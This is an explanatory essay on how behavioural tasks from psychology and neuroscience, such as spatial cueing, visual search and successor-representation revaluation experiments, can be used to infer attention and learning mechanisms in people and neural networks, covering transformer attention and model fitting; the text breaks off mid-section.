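# Behavioural tasks from neuroscience as probes of attention in neural networks

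## Attention, behavioural tasks and fitted cognitive models

In psychology, attention means prioritising some information over other information in controlling behaviour. A driver who watches the traffic light and ignores the billboard beside it is attending to the light. Psychologists cannot observe this prioritising directly, so they vary the conditions of standard tasks, called behavioural paradigms, and infer it from the pattern of responses. Researchers now give the same tasks to artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots and image recognition, hoping to draw similar inferences.

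It is not obvious that behavioural tasks can probe attention in neural networks, because a person and a network may produce the same responses for different reasons. The word "attention" is also ambiguous, since it already names an operation inside most current language models. Here, "transformer attention" refers to that operation, and "attention" alone always refers to the psychological kind.

### Attention as selection

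*Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) identifies the common core of attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. It also recounts a disagreement about how well attention is understood. William James wrote that everyone knows what attention is, and more than a century later a group of psychologists published an article titled "No one knows what attention is". *Visual attention* (Woodman, 2026) points out that most cognitive scientists who study attention in the laboratory mean selection. In everyday usage the word can refer to alertness instead, as when a student who was drowsy or daydreaming in a lecture "wasn't paying attention", and some researchers study that too.

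Xia, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Common and distinct neural mechanisms of attention*, distinguish goal-driven attention, which follows a rule, plan or motive, from stimulus-driven attention, which follows the physical properties of the stimulus (for example, a flash or a single red item in a field of green). Goal-driven attention can be set up quickly. Chapman and Denison (2025), in *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network*, give the example of someone waiting for a hired car, who can prioritise its colour in the traffic as soon as she learns it, with no training.

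Attention needs to be selective partly because a visual neuron can blend its responses to several objects. A neuron in area V4, a middle stage of the primate visual system, might fire strongly to a red vertical bar and weakly to a green horizontal one. Its receptive field, the patch of the scene that can drive it, is about 5 degrees wide, enough to take in both bars. Woodman explains that when both bars are in view and neither is attended, the neuron fires at roughly the average of its two separate rates, and no later stage could work out from that average which colours and orientations are present. When the monkey searches for the red bar, the firing rate rises to about what the red bar alone would produce. When it searches for the green bar, the rate falls, even though the bars on the screen are the same.

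Physiologists often describe such effects as changes in gain, the multiplier on a neuron's response to its input. According to Lindsay, attending to a neuron's receptive field typically raises its firing rate by 20–30%, with larger changes in later visual areas. In the influential normalization model, which Chapman and Denison summarise, attention first changes the gain, and surrounding neural activity then adjusts the result. Three parts of the psychological concept of attention will matter for networks: something gets priority, capacity is limited, and the priority changes how strongly information counts.

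### Transformer attention

A transformer is a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers, and the network revises these vectors layer by layer. Transformer attention is the step at which the vector at one position takes in information from other positions. The formula is

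softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The matrices Q, K and V hold these vectors, one row per token. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key by a dot product (multiply matching entries, add the results), which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores from growing with d. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two 64-entry vectors has variance 64 and a typical size of 8, and dividing by 8 reduces the typical size to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this division, the softmax would end up where its gradients are tiny, which would hurt training.

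Softmax then converts each row of scores into positive weights that add to one. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying a row of weights by V gives the output for that row's position, which is a weighted average of the value vectors. In a model that generates text, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so only the current and earlier tokens contribute.

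The name "attention" makes some sense. The weights depend on the input, and because they add up to one, more weight for one token means less for the others, which is a little like competition for a scarce resource. But every position has its own query, and each "head" repeats the computation with different learned matrices. The original transformer had eight heads in each of six encoder layers, so every token of the sentence to be translated had 48 sets of weights, and it is hard to say which of them would be the focus of attention.

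Lindsay's more basic objection is that transformer attention lets words be processed in the context of surrounding words but has no obvious top-down component, meaning a signal based on the needs of the task that guides what to look for. She thinks its closest relative in psychology may be priming, where an earlier stimulus alters how people process a later one. Researchers at York University in Toronto reached a similar conclusion about image models in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023). They argue that because a dot product measures similarity, the operation draws similar image patches together, which psychologists call grouping. That account may be too simple. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) found the preference for similar patches mainly in early layers, and they note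 that weight on dissimilar patches can supply useful context. By contrast, *From generative AI to the brain* suggests that stimulus-driven attention could count as a variant of the transformer operation, though with a narrower dynamic range.

Attention sinks are a major obstacle to using attention weights as a measure of which tokens matter. These sinks are a few uninformative tokens that receive a disproportionate share of the weight. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of them. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often has the largest weight in 98% of heads. One widely discussed explanation is that the weights must add up to one, so the network learns to put weight on a sink when no earlier token is relevant to the current query. A large weight may therefore mean that the head had nothing relevant to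 select.

A transformer might prioritise information in the psychological sense, but having an operation called attention is not evidence that it does, and a network without that operation might still prioritise information. Researchers therefore need a term that doesn't depend on the architecture. An attention-like representation is an internal state of a network that makes some inputs affect its output more than others, whether or not the network has a built-in attention operation. Some transformer attention weights may qualify, but a weight on a sink token probably doesn't, because its contribution to the output may be close to zero.

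### How people do the tasks

Spatial cueing goes back to an observation by Hermann von Helmholtz, who kept his gaze fixed, directed his attention to one region of a dark field, lit the field for an instant, and found that he could make out what was in that region and little elsewhere. Michael Posner developed a task that measures this effect. The subject looks at the centre of a screen, a cue indicates left or right, and a second later a target appears on one side. The subject presses a key as soon as the target appears. *Attention and the Detection of Signals* (Posner, Snyder and Davidson, 1980) starts from an experiment in which the left or right cue was correct 80% of the time and other trials had a neutral cue. Subjects responded faster to targets at the cued place than to targets after a neutral cue (the benefit), and slower to targets at the uncued place (the cost). The cueing effect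 is the difference in reaction time between cued and uncued targets. Subjects used the same key for both sides, so preparing a left or right response cannot explain the effect, and their eyes moved by more than a degree on fewer than 4% of trials.

The usual inference is that the cue shifts a limited-capacity mechanism to the expected place. Another possible explanation is that any information about a target ought to help an observer pick it out from noise, and subjects might just need less evidence before responding at the likely spot. Posner and colleagues addressed this with further conditions. Telling subjects where a letter would appear sped up detection, but telling them which letter it would be did not, which is odd if all information helps. Subjects also seemed barely able to prepare for two places that were not next to each other. Chapman and Denison cite later studies in which a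 second cue, always correct, tells people which location to report. Even with no uncertainty left about the location, the first cue still improves performance at the place it indicated and worsens it elsewhere. This is better evidence for selection than the original effect, because a purely statistical use of the first cue would no longer help.

In visual search, the subject looks for a target among distractors, and the experimenter varies the set size, which is the number of items on display. In feature search, a single property distinguishes the target, such as the colour of a red square among blue squares. In conjunction search, the target is distinguished only by a combination of properties, as with a red square among red circles and blue squares. The experimenter measures the slope of reaction time against set size. The slope is close to zero for feature search, where the target is said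 to "pop out". In conjunction search, each extra item typically adds 10–50 milliseconds, according to Woodman. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, explained the difference by proposing that the visual system registers single features everywhere at once but must direct attention to each item in turn to combine them.

Their theory also predicts that the slope when the target is present should be half the slope when it is absent, because people who check items one by one and stop at the target will check about half the items on average when it is present and all of them when it is absent. Data from the original experiments came close to that ratio. But slopes alone do not identify the mechanism. Pashler (1987) found nearly parallel lines for present and absent targets at smaller set sizes, and proposed that people move serially between clumps of items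 while processing the items within each clump together. Both accounts predict that conjunction search slows down with more items, but they differ on whether each step of the search covers one item or a clump.

Reaction time is difficult to use when testing networks, because the time a computer takes to answer need not reflect the difficulty of the display. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by showing people the displays only briefly, for instance for 1.5 seconds, so that difficulty would appear as errors and both people and networks could be scored on accuracy. This makes the comparison possible, but it replaces the classic measure with a related one.

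Stroop and flanker tasks measure interference, the loss of speed or accuracy when irrelevant information points to a different response. In the Stroop task, the subject sees a colour word printed in coloured ink, such as "red" in blue, and names the ink colour. People are slower and make more mistakes when the word and ink conflict than when they agree. A conflicting ink colour interferes much less with reading the word aloud. In the flanker task, the subject responds to a central arrow or letter while its neighbours call for the same response or the opposite one. Interference is again the difference in performance between conflicting and agreeing trials. Psychologists usually infer that selection was incomplete and that the irrelevant word or arrow was processed enough to compete for the response.

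The flanker and Stroop tasks demand different kinds of selection. Flankers differ from the target in location, so a subject can in principle exclude them by narrowing the attended region. In the Stroop task, the word and ink occupy the same place. Lindsay notes that the subject cannot prepare for a particular colour and can only prioritise one dimension, ink or word, over the other. Lindsay also describes a model of Stroop-like tasks in which competition occurs during both stimulus encoding and response preparation, and which reproduces known patterns of reaction times. An interference score alone doesn't show how much of the delay arises at each stage.

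The choice of task can reverse a conclusion about the brain. Early recordings in monkeys suggested that the superior colliculus and the frontal eye field control eye movements but play no part in attention without eye movements. Xia and colleagues recount that the task behind that conclusion required the monkeys to divide attention between the point they were looking at and a stimulus off to the side. When later experimenters had monkeys attend to one stimulus among several, neurons in both structures responded strongly.

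### Reward learning and what a model predicts

The most careful work on inferring mechanisms from choices comes from a neighbouring field, the study of how people learn from reward. Three of its basic terms are state, reward and value. Suppose an office worker leaves her building at noon and turns either left, towards a bakery, or right, towards a noodle bar. The doorway is a state, the situation in which she chooses. The reward is how much she enjoys lunch. The value of turning left is the reward she can expect from doing so. After some months, she values left at 8 out of 10 and right at 5.

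A revaluation task changes rewards or transitions after learning and tests whether choices adjust without fresh practice. It can distinguish model-based planning, which works out consequences from a learned map of which state leads to which, from model-free learning, which relies on stored values of actions without predicting what follows them. Suppose a woman usually turns left to reach a bakery, and a colleague tells her it has closed. If she uses model-based planning, she turns right that day. The news makes no difference if she relies on model-free learning. She turns left, finds the bakery shut, and lowers the stored value of turning left towards zero by a fraction set by her learning rate. At a rate of 0.2, the value falls from 8 to 6.4, then 5.1, then 4.1, and she first turns right on the fourth day, when turning left has a lower value than turning right. There are intermediate possibilities,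 such as the successor representation, a stored prediction of how often each future state will be visited from the present one.

A cognitive model is a set of equations or a program, usually with free parameters, that predicts a subject's responses trial by trial. Given the subject's own history of choices and outcomes, it assigns a probability to each option on the next trial. It uses probabilities because people are not perfectly consistent, and a parameter called decision noise sets how often choices depart from the highest-valued option. On the day after the colleague's remark, a model-free model might put the probability of turning left at 90%, and a model-based one at 10%. If the worker turns right, her choice was nine times as probable under the model-based model. One choice is weak evidence, since noise alone would send a model-free learner to the right one day in ten, but the ratios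 multiply over repeated tests.

Fitting a model means finding the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. Researchers then compare the fitted models, preferably on choices they didn't use for fitting. This comparison is only useful if the task leads the models to predict different choices. In the months before the bakery closed, both models would have given almost the same probabilities every day, so researchers could not have told them apart with any amount of data from those months.

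Most of the method below comes from two studies of reward learning, not attention. Ida Momennejad and colleagues (2017) built revaluation tasks in which model-free learning, model-based planning and the successor representation lead to different patterns of choice. Maria Eckstein and colleagues (2022) had the same people do several learning tasks and asked whether parameters such as the learning rate keep their meaning from one task to the next. The same questions apply to attention, though the findings don't, because researchers also measure a search slope or an interference score in one task and then treat it as a property of the subject.

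Maria Eckstein is a different researcher from Miguel Eckstein, a vision scientist who, with colleagues, trained networks on a cueing task. Chapman and Denison discuss Miguel Eckstein's work.

Researchers disagree about how to infer a mechanism from responses. Some rely on task design, choosing a task in which the candidate mechanisms lead to different choices. Others distrust any fitted parameter outside the task that produced it. A third group prefers to learn the cognitive model from data, because models written by hand may leave out the right one. Still others hold that behaviour can only suggest a mechanism, and that confirming it requires looking inside the system. This is very hard in a brain, because physiologists can record from only a tiny fraction of its neurons, but a researcher can read out every unit of a network whose files are available.

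## The view that a well-designed task can identify a mechanism from choices

For decades, much of the evidence that animals plan came from rats pressing levers. The experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, feeds it that food until it no longer wants any, and then returns it to the lever with the dispenser switched off. The rat can't learn from these new presses that the food is no longer worth pressing for, so if it presses less, it seems to have worked out what pressing leads to. Rats do press less after moderate training, but after extensive training they often keep pressing, which looks like model-free learning.

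Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, point out that planning is not the only explanation for a rat pressing the lever less after the food loses value. The experiment changes the food's value but not what pressing the lever produces. A rat that had stored the prediction that food follows pressing could combine it with the food's new value and press less, without planning. Slopes in conjunction search can likewise be explained by more than one mechanism.

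Researchers who trust task design think the solution is a task in which little depends on the exact values of fitted parameters. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) built such a task to study planning. They kept the change in reward from older experiments and added a change in the transitions between states.

### The successor representation

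The successor representation is a matrix, M, with one row and one column for each state. The entry in row i and column j is the number of visits to state j that the learner expects after starting in state i. A visit n steps ahead counts as γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later visits can count for less.

M depends on T, the matrix of one-step transitions, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. These probabilities reflect both the environment and the learner's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Squaring T gives the probabilities for two steps ahead, cubing it gives those for three, and so on. Adding up the discounted visits gives

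M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

where I is the identity matrix, which counts the starting state as one visit. Multiplying this series by γT reproduces every term except the first, so M − γTM = I, and therefore

M = (I − γT)⁻¹

If R is the list of rewards, one for each state, the values of all the states are

V = MR

In words, the value of a state is the sum of the rewards in all the states that may follow, each multiplied by its expected number of visits. (Carvalho and colleagues start counting one step later, which puts an extra T in front of the inverse but doesn't affect the argument.)

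A learner does not need to know T or invert a matrix to acquire M. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, describe a rule that builds it from experience. After each move from a state s to a state s′, the learner revises row s:

M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + α[1ₛ + γM(s′,·) − M(s,·)]

Here α is the learning rate and 1ₛ is a row with a 1 in column s and zeros elsewhere. The first two terms in the brackets give a new estimate, which is the current visit to s plus the discounted visits that the learner already expects from s′. Row s shifts a fraction α of the way towards this estimate. Model-free learning updates values in the same way, but it predicts reward instead of visits. The test depends on the fact that each move changes only the row of the state the learner has just left.

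### Swapping rewards and swapping transitions

One path, 1→3→5, ends with $10, and another, 2→4→6, ends with $1. Both end after three states, so γ can be 1, and every visit counts in full. After enough practice, row 1 of M has 1s in columns 1, 3 and 5, row 2 has 1s in columns 2, 4 and 6, and the other entries in both rows are 0. State 1 is worth $10 and state 2 is worth $1.

Suppose the rewards swap, so that state 5 pays $1 and state 6 pays $10, and the learner finds this out from trips that start at states 3 and 4. Every entry of M is still correct, so the learner only has to update R. Multiplying M by the new R gives V(1) = 1 and V(2) = 10. The learner switches to state 2, though it has never travelled from state 2 to a $10 reward.

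Now suppose the rewards stay the same but the transitions swap, so that 3 leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. The learner again starts only from states 3 and 4, so it revises rows 3 and 4 but not rows 1 and 2. Row 1 still predicts a visit to state 5, so V(1) is still 10 and the learner still prefers state 1. Its stored values are now inconsistent, because it values state 1 at $10 even though state 1 leads only to state 3, which it values at $1.

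A model-free learner fails both tests because trips from state 3 cannot change its stored value of 10 for state 1. A model-based learner passes both because its map and rewards are up to date when it chooses.

| Learner | What it stores | After the rewards swap | After the transitions swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Value of each state | Stays with state 1 (10 against 1) | Stays with state 1 (10 against 1) |
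| Model-based | One-step transitions and rewards | Switches to state 2 (1 against 10) | Switches to state 2 (1 against 10) |
| Successor representation | Long-run visits and rewards | Switches to state 2 (1 against 10) | Stays with state 1 (10 against 1) |

The best argument for this kind of design is that changing a learner's parameters cannot make it pass a test that its way of storing information rules out. Russek and colleagues simulated these learners in mazes under a wide range of parameter settings. A poor setting could make a capable learner fail a test, but no setting let an incapable learner pass. A researcher who sees a person pass therefore doesn't need to know that person's learning rate to reject the model-free account. A mixture of model-free learning and planning cannot explain a difference between the two tests either, because both methods treat the two changes alike, so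 adding some model-free learning lowers both scores equally.

The successor learner's failure is also temporary. If it walks both full paths again with a learning rate of 0.2, the row 1 prediction for state 5 falls from 1 to 0.8, and the one for state 6 rises from 0 to 0.2. State 1 is then worth $8.20 and state 2 is worth $2.80. After three walks along each path the values are almost equal, at $5.61 and $5.39, and after the fourth the learner prefers state 2. The experimenter must therefore test people before they travel from the starting states again.

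### The human experiments

In the first experiment, 58 people each played 20 games. In the learning phase, they watched two three-state sequences, each leading to a reward, without making any moves. After every five stimuli they said which middle state they preferred, and at the end of the phase they rated on a continuous scale which starting state would lead to more reward. In the relearning phase, the sequences began at the middle states. In some games the rewards swapped (reward revaluation), in others the transitions swapped (transition revaluation), and in control games nothing changed. Participants then rated the starting states again, with up to 20 seconds to answer. The task needs only a series of states and rewards, so researchers could later present it to language models as text.

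Momennejad and colleagues measured how much people's preference shifted towards the starting state that had become the better one. Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, who later simulated the experiment, report in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) that the shift averaged 0.52 after reward revaluation and 0.45 after transition revaluation, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete reversal). Momennejad and colleagues found the difference statistically reliable (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). In control games the average change was not distinguishable from zero, so forgetting or careless rating cannot explain the result.

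The human results rule out purely model-free learners, which would have scored zero in both the reward and transition revaluation conditions. They also rule out planners, with or without a model-free component, which would have scored the same in both. But the difference between the two conditions, which is the evidence for the successor representation, is fairly small, with a standardised effect of about 0.38 (the t statistic divided by the square root of the number of participants). The same calculation gives about 1.2 for transition revaluation against control, where a pure successor learner would have shown no difference.

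Momennejad and colleagues therefore proposed that people combine the successor representation with planning. In their simplest version, the rating is a weighted average of the ratings the two learners would give. Under this model, only planning contributes after a transition change, while both contribute after a reward change, so planning's weight in the human averages is roughly 0.45 divided by 0.52, or 87%. This assumes that both learners respond equally strongly to a change they can handle. Still, "people use the successor representation" would be a misleading summary of the experiment, because participants mostly did what a planner would do.

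Response times gave some support to the combination. People took longer to rate the starting states after transition revaluation than after reward revaluation (t(57) = 2.08, p < 0.05), and both conditions were slower than control. If people use laborious planning mainly when their stored predictions are out of date, they should be slowest after transition revaluation. However, people also tend to be slow when two options seem about equally good, and the starting states would seem that way to a half-updated successor learner. In the example above, its values for them differ by 22 cents after three walks along each path.

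### Policy revaluation

A simpler explanation of the gap is that people might be planners who learn about rewards faster than about transitions. They would then do worse after a transition change because they had not fully learned it, even without stored long-run predictions. Momennejad and colleagues had one check on this in the first experiment, where participants reached the learning criterion no sooner in one condition than in the other. But the check was coarse, because the relearning phase could end only after 15 or 20 stimuli. Participants were asked to pick the better middle state once every five stimuli, and the phase ended once they had picked it three times or after 20 stimuli.

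The second experiment offered a better test. Participants explored a castle in which a choice in the first room led to one of two further rooms, and a choice there led to one of three final rooms containing rewards. Each of the four games had a different condition. To exclude people who had not learned the right choices, Momennejad and colleagues required three correct choices in the last four visits to each room. Participants then completed nine relearning trials without returning to the first room, before making a single test choice from it. In the transition condition, the set of available doors changed during relearning. The new condition, policy revaluation, changed only a reward, in a room that people had learned to avoid.

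Suppose the left room has doors to $0 and $15, and the right room has doors to $15 and $30. A participant soon learns to go right and take the $30, and to take the $15 on the occasional trip left. The participant then discovers that the $0 room now contains $45. A planner who knows where the doors lead goes left at once, even if it is slow to learn transitions, because no transition has changed. A successor learner has recorded that going left led to the $15 room, so it multiplies the new $45 by an expected number of visits close to zero, still values going left at about $15, and goes right.

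Policy revaluation can distinguish between two explanations that both fit the results of transition revaluation. If people simply learn rewards faster than transitions, they should handle policy revaluation as well as an ordinary reward change. If they rely on a successor representation, they should handle it about as badly as a transition change. According to Carvalho and colleagues' summary, people did significantly worse after policy revaluation than after reward revaluation, and about as well as after transition revaluation. This is strong evidence against the simple learning-rate explanation, at least for that task. It also shows that task design can resolve an objection that better curve-fitting probably could not, since a planner with two adjustable learning rates can reproduce almost any gap between reward and transition changes.

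The successor learner fails here because M reflects its own past choices. Experiments suggest that past behaviour matters in this way for rats too. Karn and Munn let rats explore a maze without food before introducing a reward. Rats whose exploration always ended at the future food site later learned faster than rats that explored for the same time but left the maze from arbitrary places. Both groups learned faster than rats that had not explored. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, trained a successor learner in simulated mazes and found that exploration directed at the future reward helped more than random, misdirected or no exploration. Their model also replays stored experience and matches the animals only qualitatively, so it shows that a successor representation could produce the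 pattern, but not that rats have one.

### Why people partly succeed after a transition change

Neither a successor learner nor a model-free learner can pass the transition test without returning to the start, but people largely did. The weighted-average model explains this by adding a planner. Several other accounts explain it without a planner, and they differ on when the stored predictions change.

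People may mentally replay old experiences between trials. Russek and colleagues simulated a learner that stores every transition and later samples from memory, applying the update rule to each sample as if it were a new experience. In the example with two paths, replaying the step from 1 to 3 four times would have the same effect as four real trips. The version they studied stores predictions for each combination of state and action. Its replay updates use the best action available under current rewards, so it can also solve policy revaluation, which it did in simulation with 10,000 samples. With too little replay, it still passes reward revaluation but fails the other two tests. A learner that uses replay to update values directly, without a successor representation, would fail all three.

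If people rely on replay, shortening the rest before the test, or filling it with a distracting task, should hurt performance after transition and policy changes but leave performance after reward changes mostly intact. If they plan at the moment of choice, rushing the choice should cause that drop instead. Momennejad and colleagues gave people 20 seconds to make the final rating, which left ample time for planning and perhaps some for replay.

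Russek and colleagues also considered a learner that stores the one-step transitions, T, and recomputes M from them just before choosing. It passes transition revaluation because it computes M from the updated T. But T still includes the old policy, so the learner fails policy revaluation. On its own, it explains the human data poorly, since people did about equally well in both conditions.

*Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (Geerts, Stachenfeld and Burgess, 2019) showed that partial success needs neither planning nor replay. Its learner treats M as uncertain and tracks how errors in its entries vary together, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating uncertain estimates as observations arrive. During the learning phase, the predictions from states 1 and 3 rise and fall together. When the learner later sees state 3 lead to state 6, it revises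 the prediction for state 3 and, to a lesser extent, the one for state 1, which it has not revisited. In simulation this produced partial transition revaluation. The method needs much more memory, because with six states M has 36 entries and the table of how they vary together has 36 × 36, or 1,296. Geerts and colleagues left policy revaluation for later work, so they had not yet run the most important test of their account against the learning-rate explanation.

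Giallanza and colleagues offer an account based on memory for single events. Their network stores each experience together with a context, a running blend of the states that came before it. To evaluate state 1, it retrieves a similar memory, adds the reward in it, updates the context and retrieves again, so that it steps through a possible future. After a transition change, the old memories of state 5 still carry a trace of state 1, while the new memories of state 6 carry a trace only of state 3. A simulated trip from state 1 therefore sometimes goes to state 5 by mistake. Over 58 runs the network scored 0.52 after reward revaluation, the same as people, and 0.34 after transition revaluation, where people scored 0.45. It gets the direction right but makes the gap more than twice as large. (Giallanza and colleagues also give t = 10.148 for the human gap. That is the statistic for reward revaluation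 against control, and it makes the gap look much more secure than it was.)

All of these accounts involve storing something about what follows over several steps or, in the case of the memory network, what came before. The original results are good evidence that people store such information, but much weaker evidence about the form it takes, because many mechanisms that nobody had in mind when designing the task could produce the same pattern of two or three average scores.

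### A larger experiment in 2026

In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-risk drinkers rely more on the successor representation, which can look like habit. They ran an extended version of the castle task online with 520 people who drink alcohol, half of them at high-risk levels. Participants moved through ten states, collecting either drinks in a virtual bar or hidden cash in a virtual apartment. They did 24 learning trials beginning at the start, nine relearning trials beginning at later states, and five test trials without feedback about the outcome.

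The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment offer the clearest comparison with the earlier work. They adapted far better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, as a successor learner would. The gap was larger than in the 2017 study, because after a transition change they switched paths no more often than in a control condition where switching was a mistake. This is hard to reconcile with the accounts that explain partial success, since a planner, enough replay or a Kalman filter should each have produced at least some improvement. Musial and colleagues suggest that the larger environment made planning too demanding, and that people had no chance to discover that their old predictions were wrong.

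In a preregistered test, people did as well after policy revaluation as after ordinary reward revaluation, and much better than after transition revaluation. The same held across all 520 participants. An ordinary successor learner could do this well after policy revaluation if it had often tried the worst path during learning, but participants took that path on only about 1% of learning trials in the policy condition.

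Musial and colleagues looked for other explanations after seeing this pattern. One is a planner that learns rewards faster than transitions, though the policy condition had seemed to rule this out in 2017. Another is a successor representation that assumes random choices. In the castle example, such a learner would value the left room at the average of what is behind its two doors. Before the change, the left room is worth $7.50 and the right room $22.50. After the $45 appears, the left room is worth $30, so the learner goes left. It would still fail after a transition change, because its averages would be based on where the doors used to lead. Participants had to take each of the four paths once at the beginning, which may have encouraged them to form a map that did not depend on their later preferences.

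| | Ordinary reward change | Transition change | Reward in a neglected place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that learns transitions slowly | Passes | Does worse | Passes |
| Successor learner, own past choices | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Successor learner, random choices | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| People in Momennejad and colleagues | Best | Worse | Worse |
| People in Musial and colleagues | Good | Poor | Good |

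Musial and colleagues favour a version of the random-choice account that stores only visits to a few goal states, combined with some model-free learning, but they accept that the data do not exclude the planner. Their model comparison does little to separate the two. They used the Bayesian information criterion, on which lower scores are better and each extra parameter adds a penalty. Among the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment, the reduced successor model scored 141.3 on average and the planner 148.3. But the planner has an additional learning rate, which adds a penalty of about 5 points with at least 125 free-choice trials per person. For all participants, with a model-free component in both models, the gap is 5.2 points, roughly the penalty alone. The two models may therefore describe people's choices about equally well.

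Response times provide somewhat better evidence. The low-risk drinkers in the apartment took 529 milliseconds on average after a transition change, 576 after a reward change and 596 after policy revaluation. People would have reason to be fastest after a transition change if they were consulting old predictions, but no obvious reason if they were planning with uncertain knowledge of the new transitions. A transition change alters neither the stored map of the early states nor the list of rewards, so the choice seems as easy as before to someone relying on old predictions. The order was the reverse in 2017, when people were slowest after transition changes. That would make sense if the earlier participants sometimes noticed the problem and worked out the answer, while most of the later ones did not.

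High-risk drinkers did not rely more on successor-like predictions than low-risk drinkers did. But in the virtual bar, both groups showed a smaller gap between their responses to reward changes and to transition changes, apparently because they relied more on model-free values. The mechanism that a task reveals can therefore depend on the setting, even when the task's structure stays the same.

The simulations in this study also qualify the claim that the successes and failures are categorical. Planners and model-free learners never produced the gap at any parameter setting, so the gap is still evidence against both. But in this larger task, the ordinary successor learner produced the gap only when it discounted the future strongly. With weak discounting, it failed every kind of revaluation, so a person who doesn't show the gap might still be using a successor representation.

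Musial and colleagues propose adding relearning trials to separate the remaining explanations. More practice from the later states would let a planner that learns transitions slowly catch up, but a successor learner would not catch up however long it practised, unless it replayed old experience between trials.

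## The view that fitted parameters depend on the task

One explanation that Musial and colleagues could not rule out was a planner with a low learning rate for transitions. Psychologists often treat a number like this as a stable trait of a person and compare it across experiments, age groups or clinics. Other researchers think this is often a mistake. They accept that a learning rate can describe how someone behaved in one task, but they expect the same person's learning rate to differ in the next task, and they doubt that it reflects the same mental process in both.

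### From choices to parameters

The simplest learning model has two equations. Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between two boxes, and each choice either earns a coin (r = 1) or earns nothing (r = 0). The model stores a value V for each box and updates the value of the chosen box after each outcome:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here α is the learning rate, and r − V is the prediction error, the difference between the reward that arrived and the reward the learner expected. The second equation is a softmax, which turns the two values into choice probabilities:

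P(left) = exp(βV(left)) / [exp(βV(left)) + exp(βV(right))]

A larger inverse temperature, β, makes decisions less noisy. If the values of the boxes differ by 0.5, the model chooses the better box 62% of the time when β is 1 and 92% of the time when β is 5.

The likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the person's whole sequence of choices. Suppose she chooses left and wins, chooses left again and loses, and then switches to right. If both values start at 0 and β is 3, a model with α = 0.6 gives her three choices probabilities of 0.50, 0.86 and 0.33, which multiply to 0.14. With α = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.57 and 0.43, which multiply to 0.12. The higher learning rate fits slightly better because it makes her repeat after the win much more probable, though it makes the later switch less probable. Three choices are too few to decide between the two rates. A fitting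 program does the same calculation for a hundred or more choices and searches for the α and β with the highest likelihood.

The best-fitting parameters can be hard to find. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, analyse a version of the model in which the values of both boxes fade a little on every trial. A reward that is k trials older than the latest one then adds αβ(1 − α)ᵏ to the score of its box. Because the parameters multiply each other, the fitting problem is not convex, so the likelihood can have several peaks and a program that only climbs uphill may stop on a lower one. Zhu and colleagues instead require only that older rewards never count for more than newer ones, which makes the problem convex. In their tests, this worked about as well as the best existing methods and took much less time.

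Because α and β are multiplied, quite different parameters can also make similar predictions. The latest reward adds 0.6 to the score of its box whether α = 0.1 and β = 6 or α = 0.6 and β = 1. The two settings differ only in how fast the effect fades, by 10% or by 60% per trial, and this may be hard to estimate from a short record. In *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues compared a standard search method with a neural network trained to estimate parameters. Across ten datasets, the two methods gave substantially different parameters but fitted the choices almost equally well. Some disagreements between published learning rates may therefore come from the software used to fit them.

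Researchers penalise extra parameters when comparing fitted models because adding one can never make the best fit worse. The Bayesian information criterion, which Musial and colleagues used, adds a penalty of ln(n) for each parameter, where n is the number of choices, and subtracts twice the log-likelihood. For 120 choices the penalty is 4.8, so an additional parameter is worth having only if it makes the person's whole set of choices about 11 times as probable.

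The model that wins a comparison can still be a bad one, since the criterion only ranks the models being compared. A useful check is to let the fitted model make its own choices and see whether they resemble the person's. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) gives the example of a model that repeats the previous choice. It predicts choices reasonably well in a task where the rewarded option changes once, because people mostly repeat themselves and the researcher supplies the person's real previous choice on every trial. If the model had to rely on its own previous choice, it would stay with one option forever, regardless of the rewards.

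Another check is parameter recovery. The researcher simulates learners with known parameters, fits the model to their choices, and sees whether the fit recovers the original values. If a simulated learning rate of 0.6 is estimated as 0.3, an estimate of 0.3 for a real person is unreliable. Good recovery is necessary but not very reassuring by itself, because it shows only that the method would find the right value if the person worked like the model.

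### Why a learning rate has no meaning outside its task

Suppose a box has been giving a reward 80% of the time, so its value is 0.8, and then gives none on three choices in a row. With α = 0.6, the value falls to 0.32, 0.13 and 0.05. With α = 0.1, it falls to 0.72, 0.65 and 0.58.

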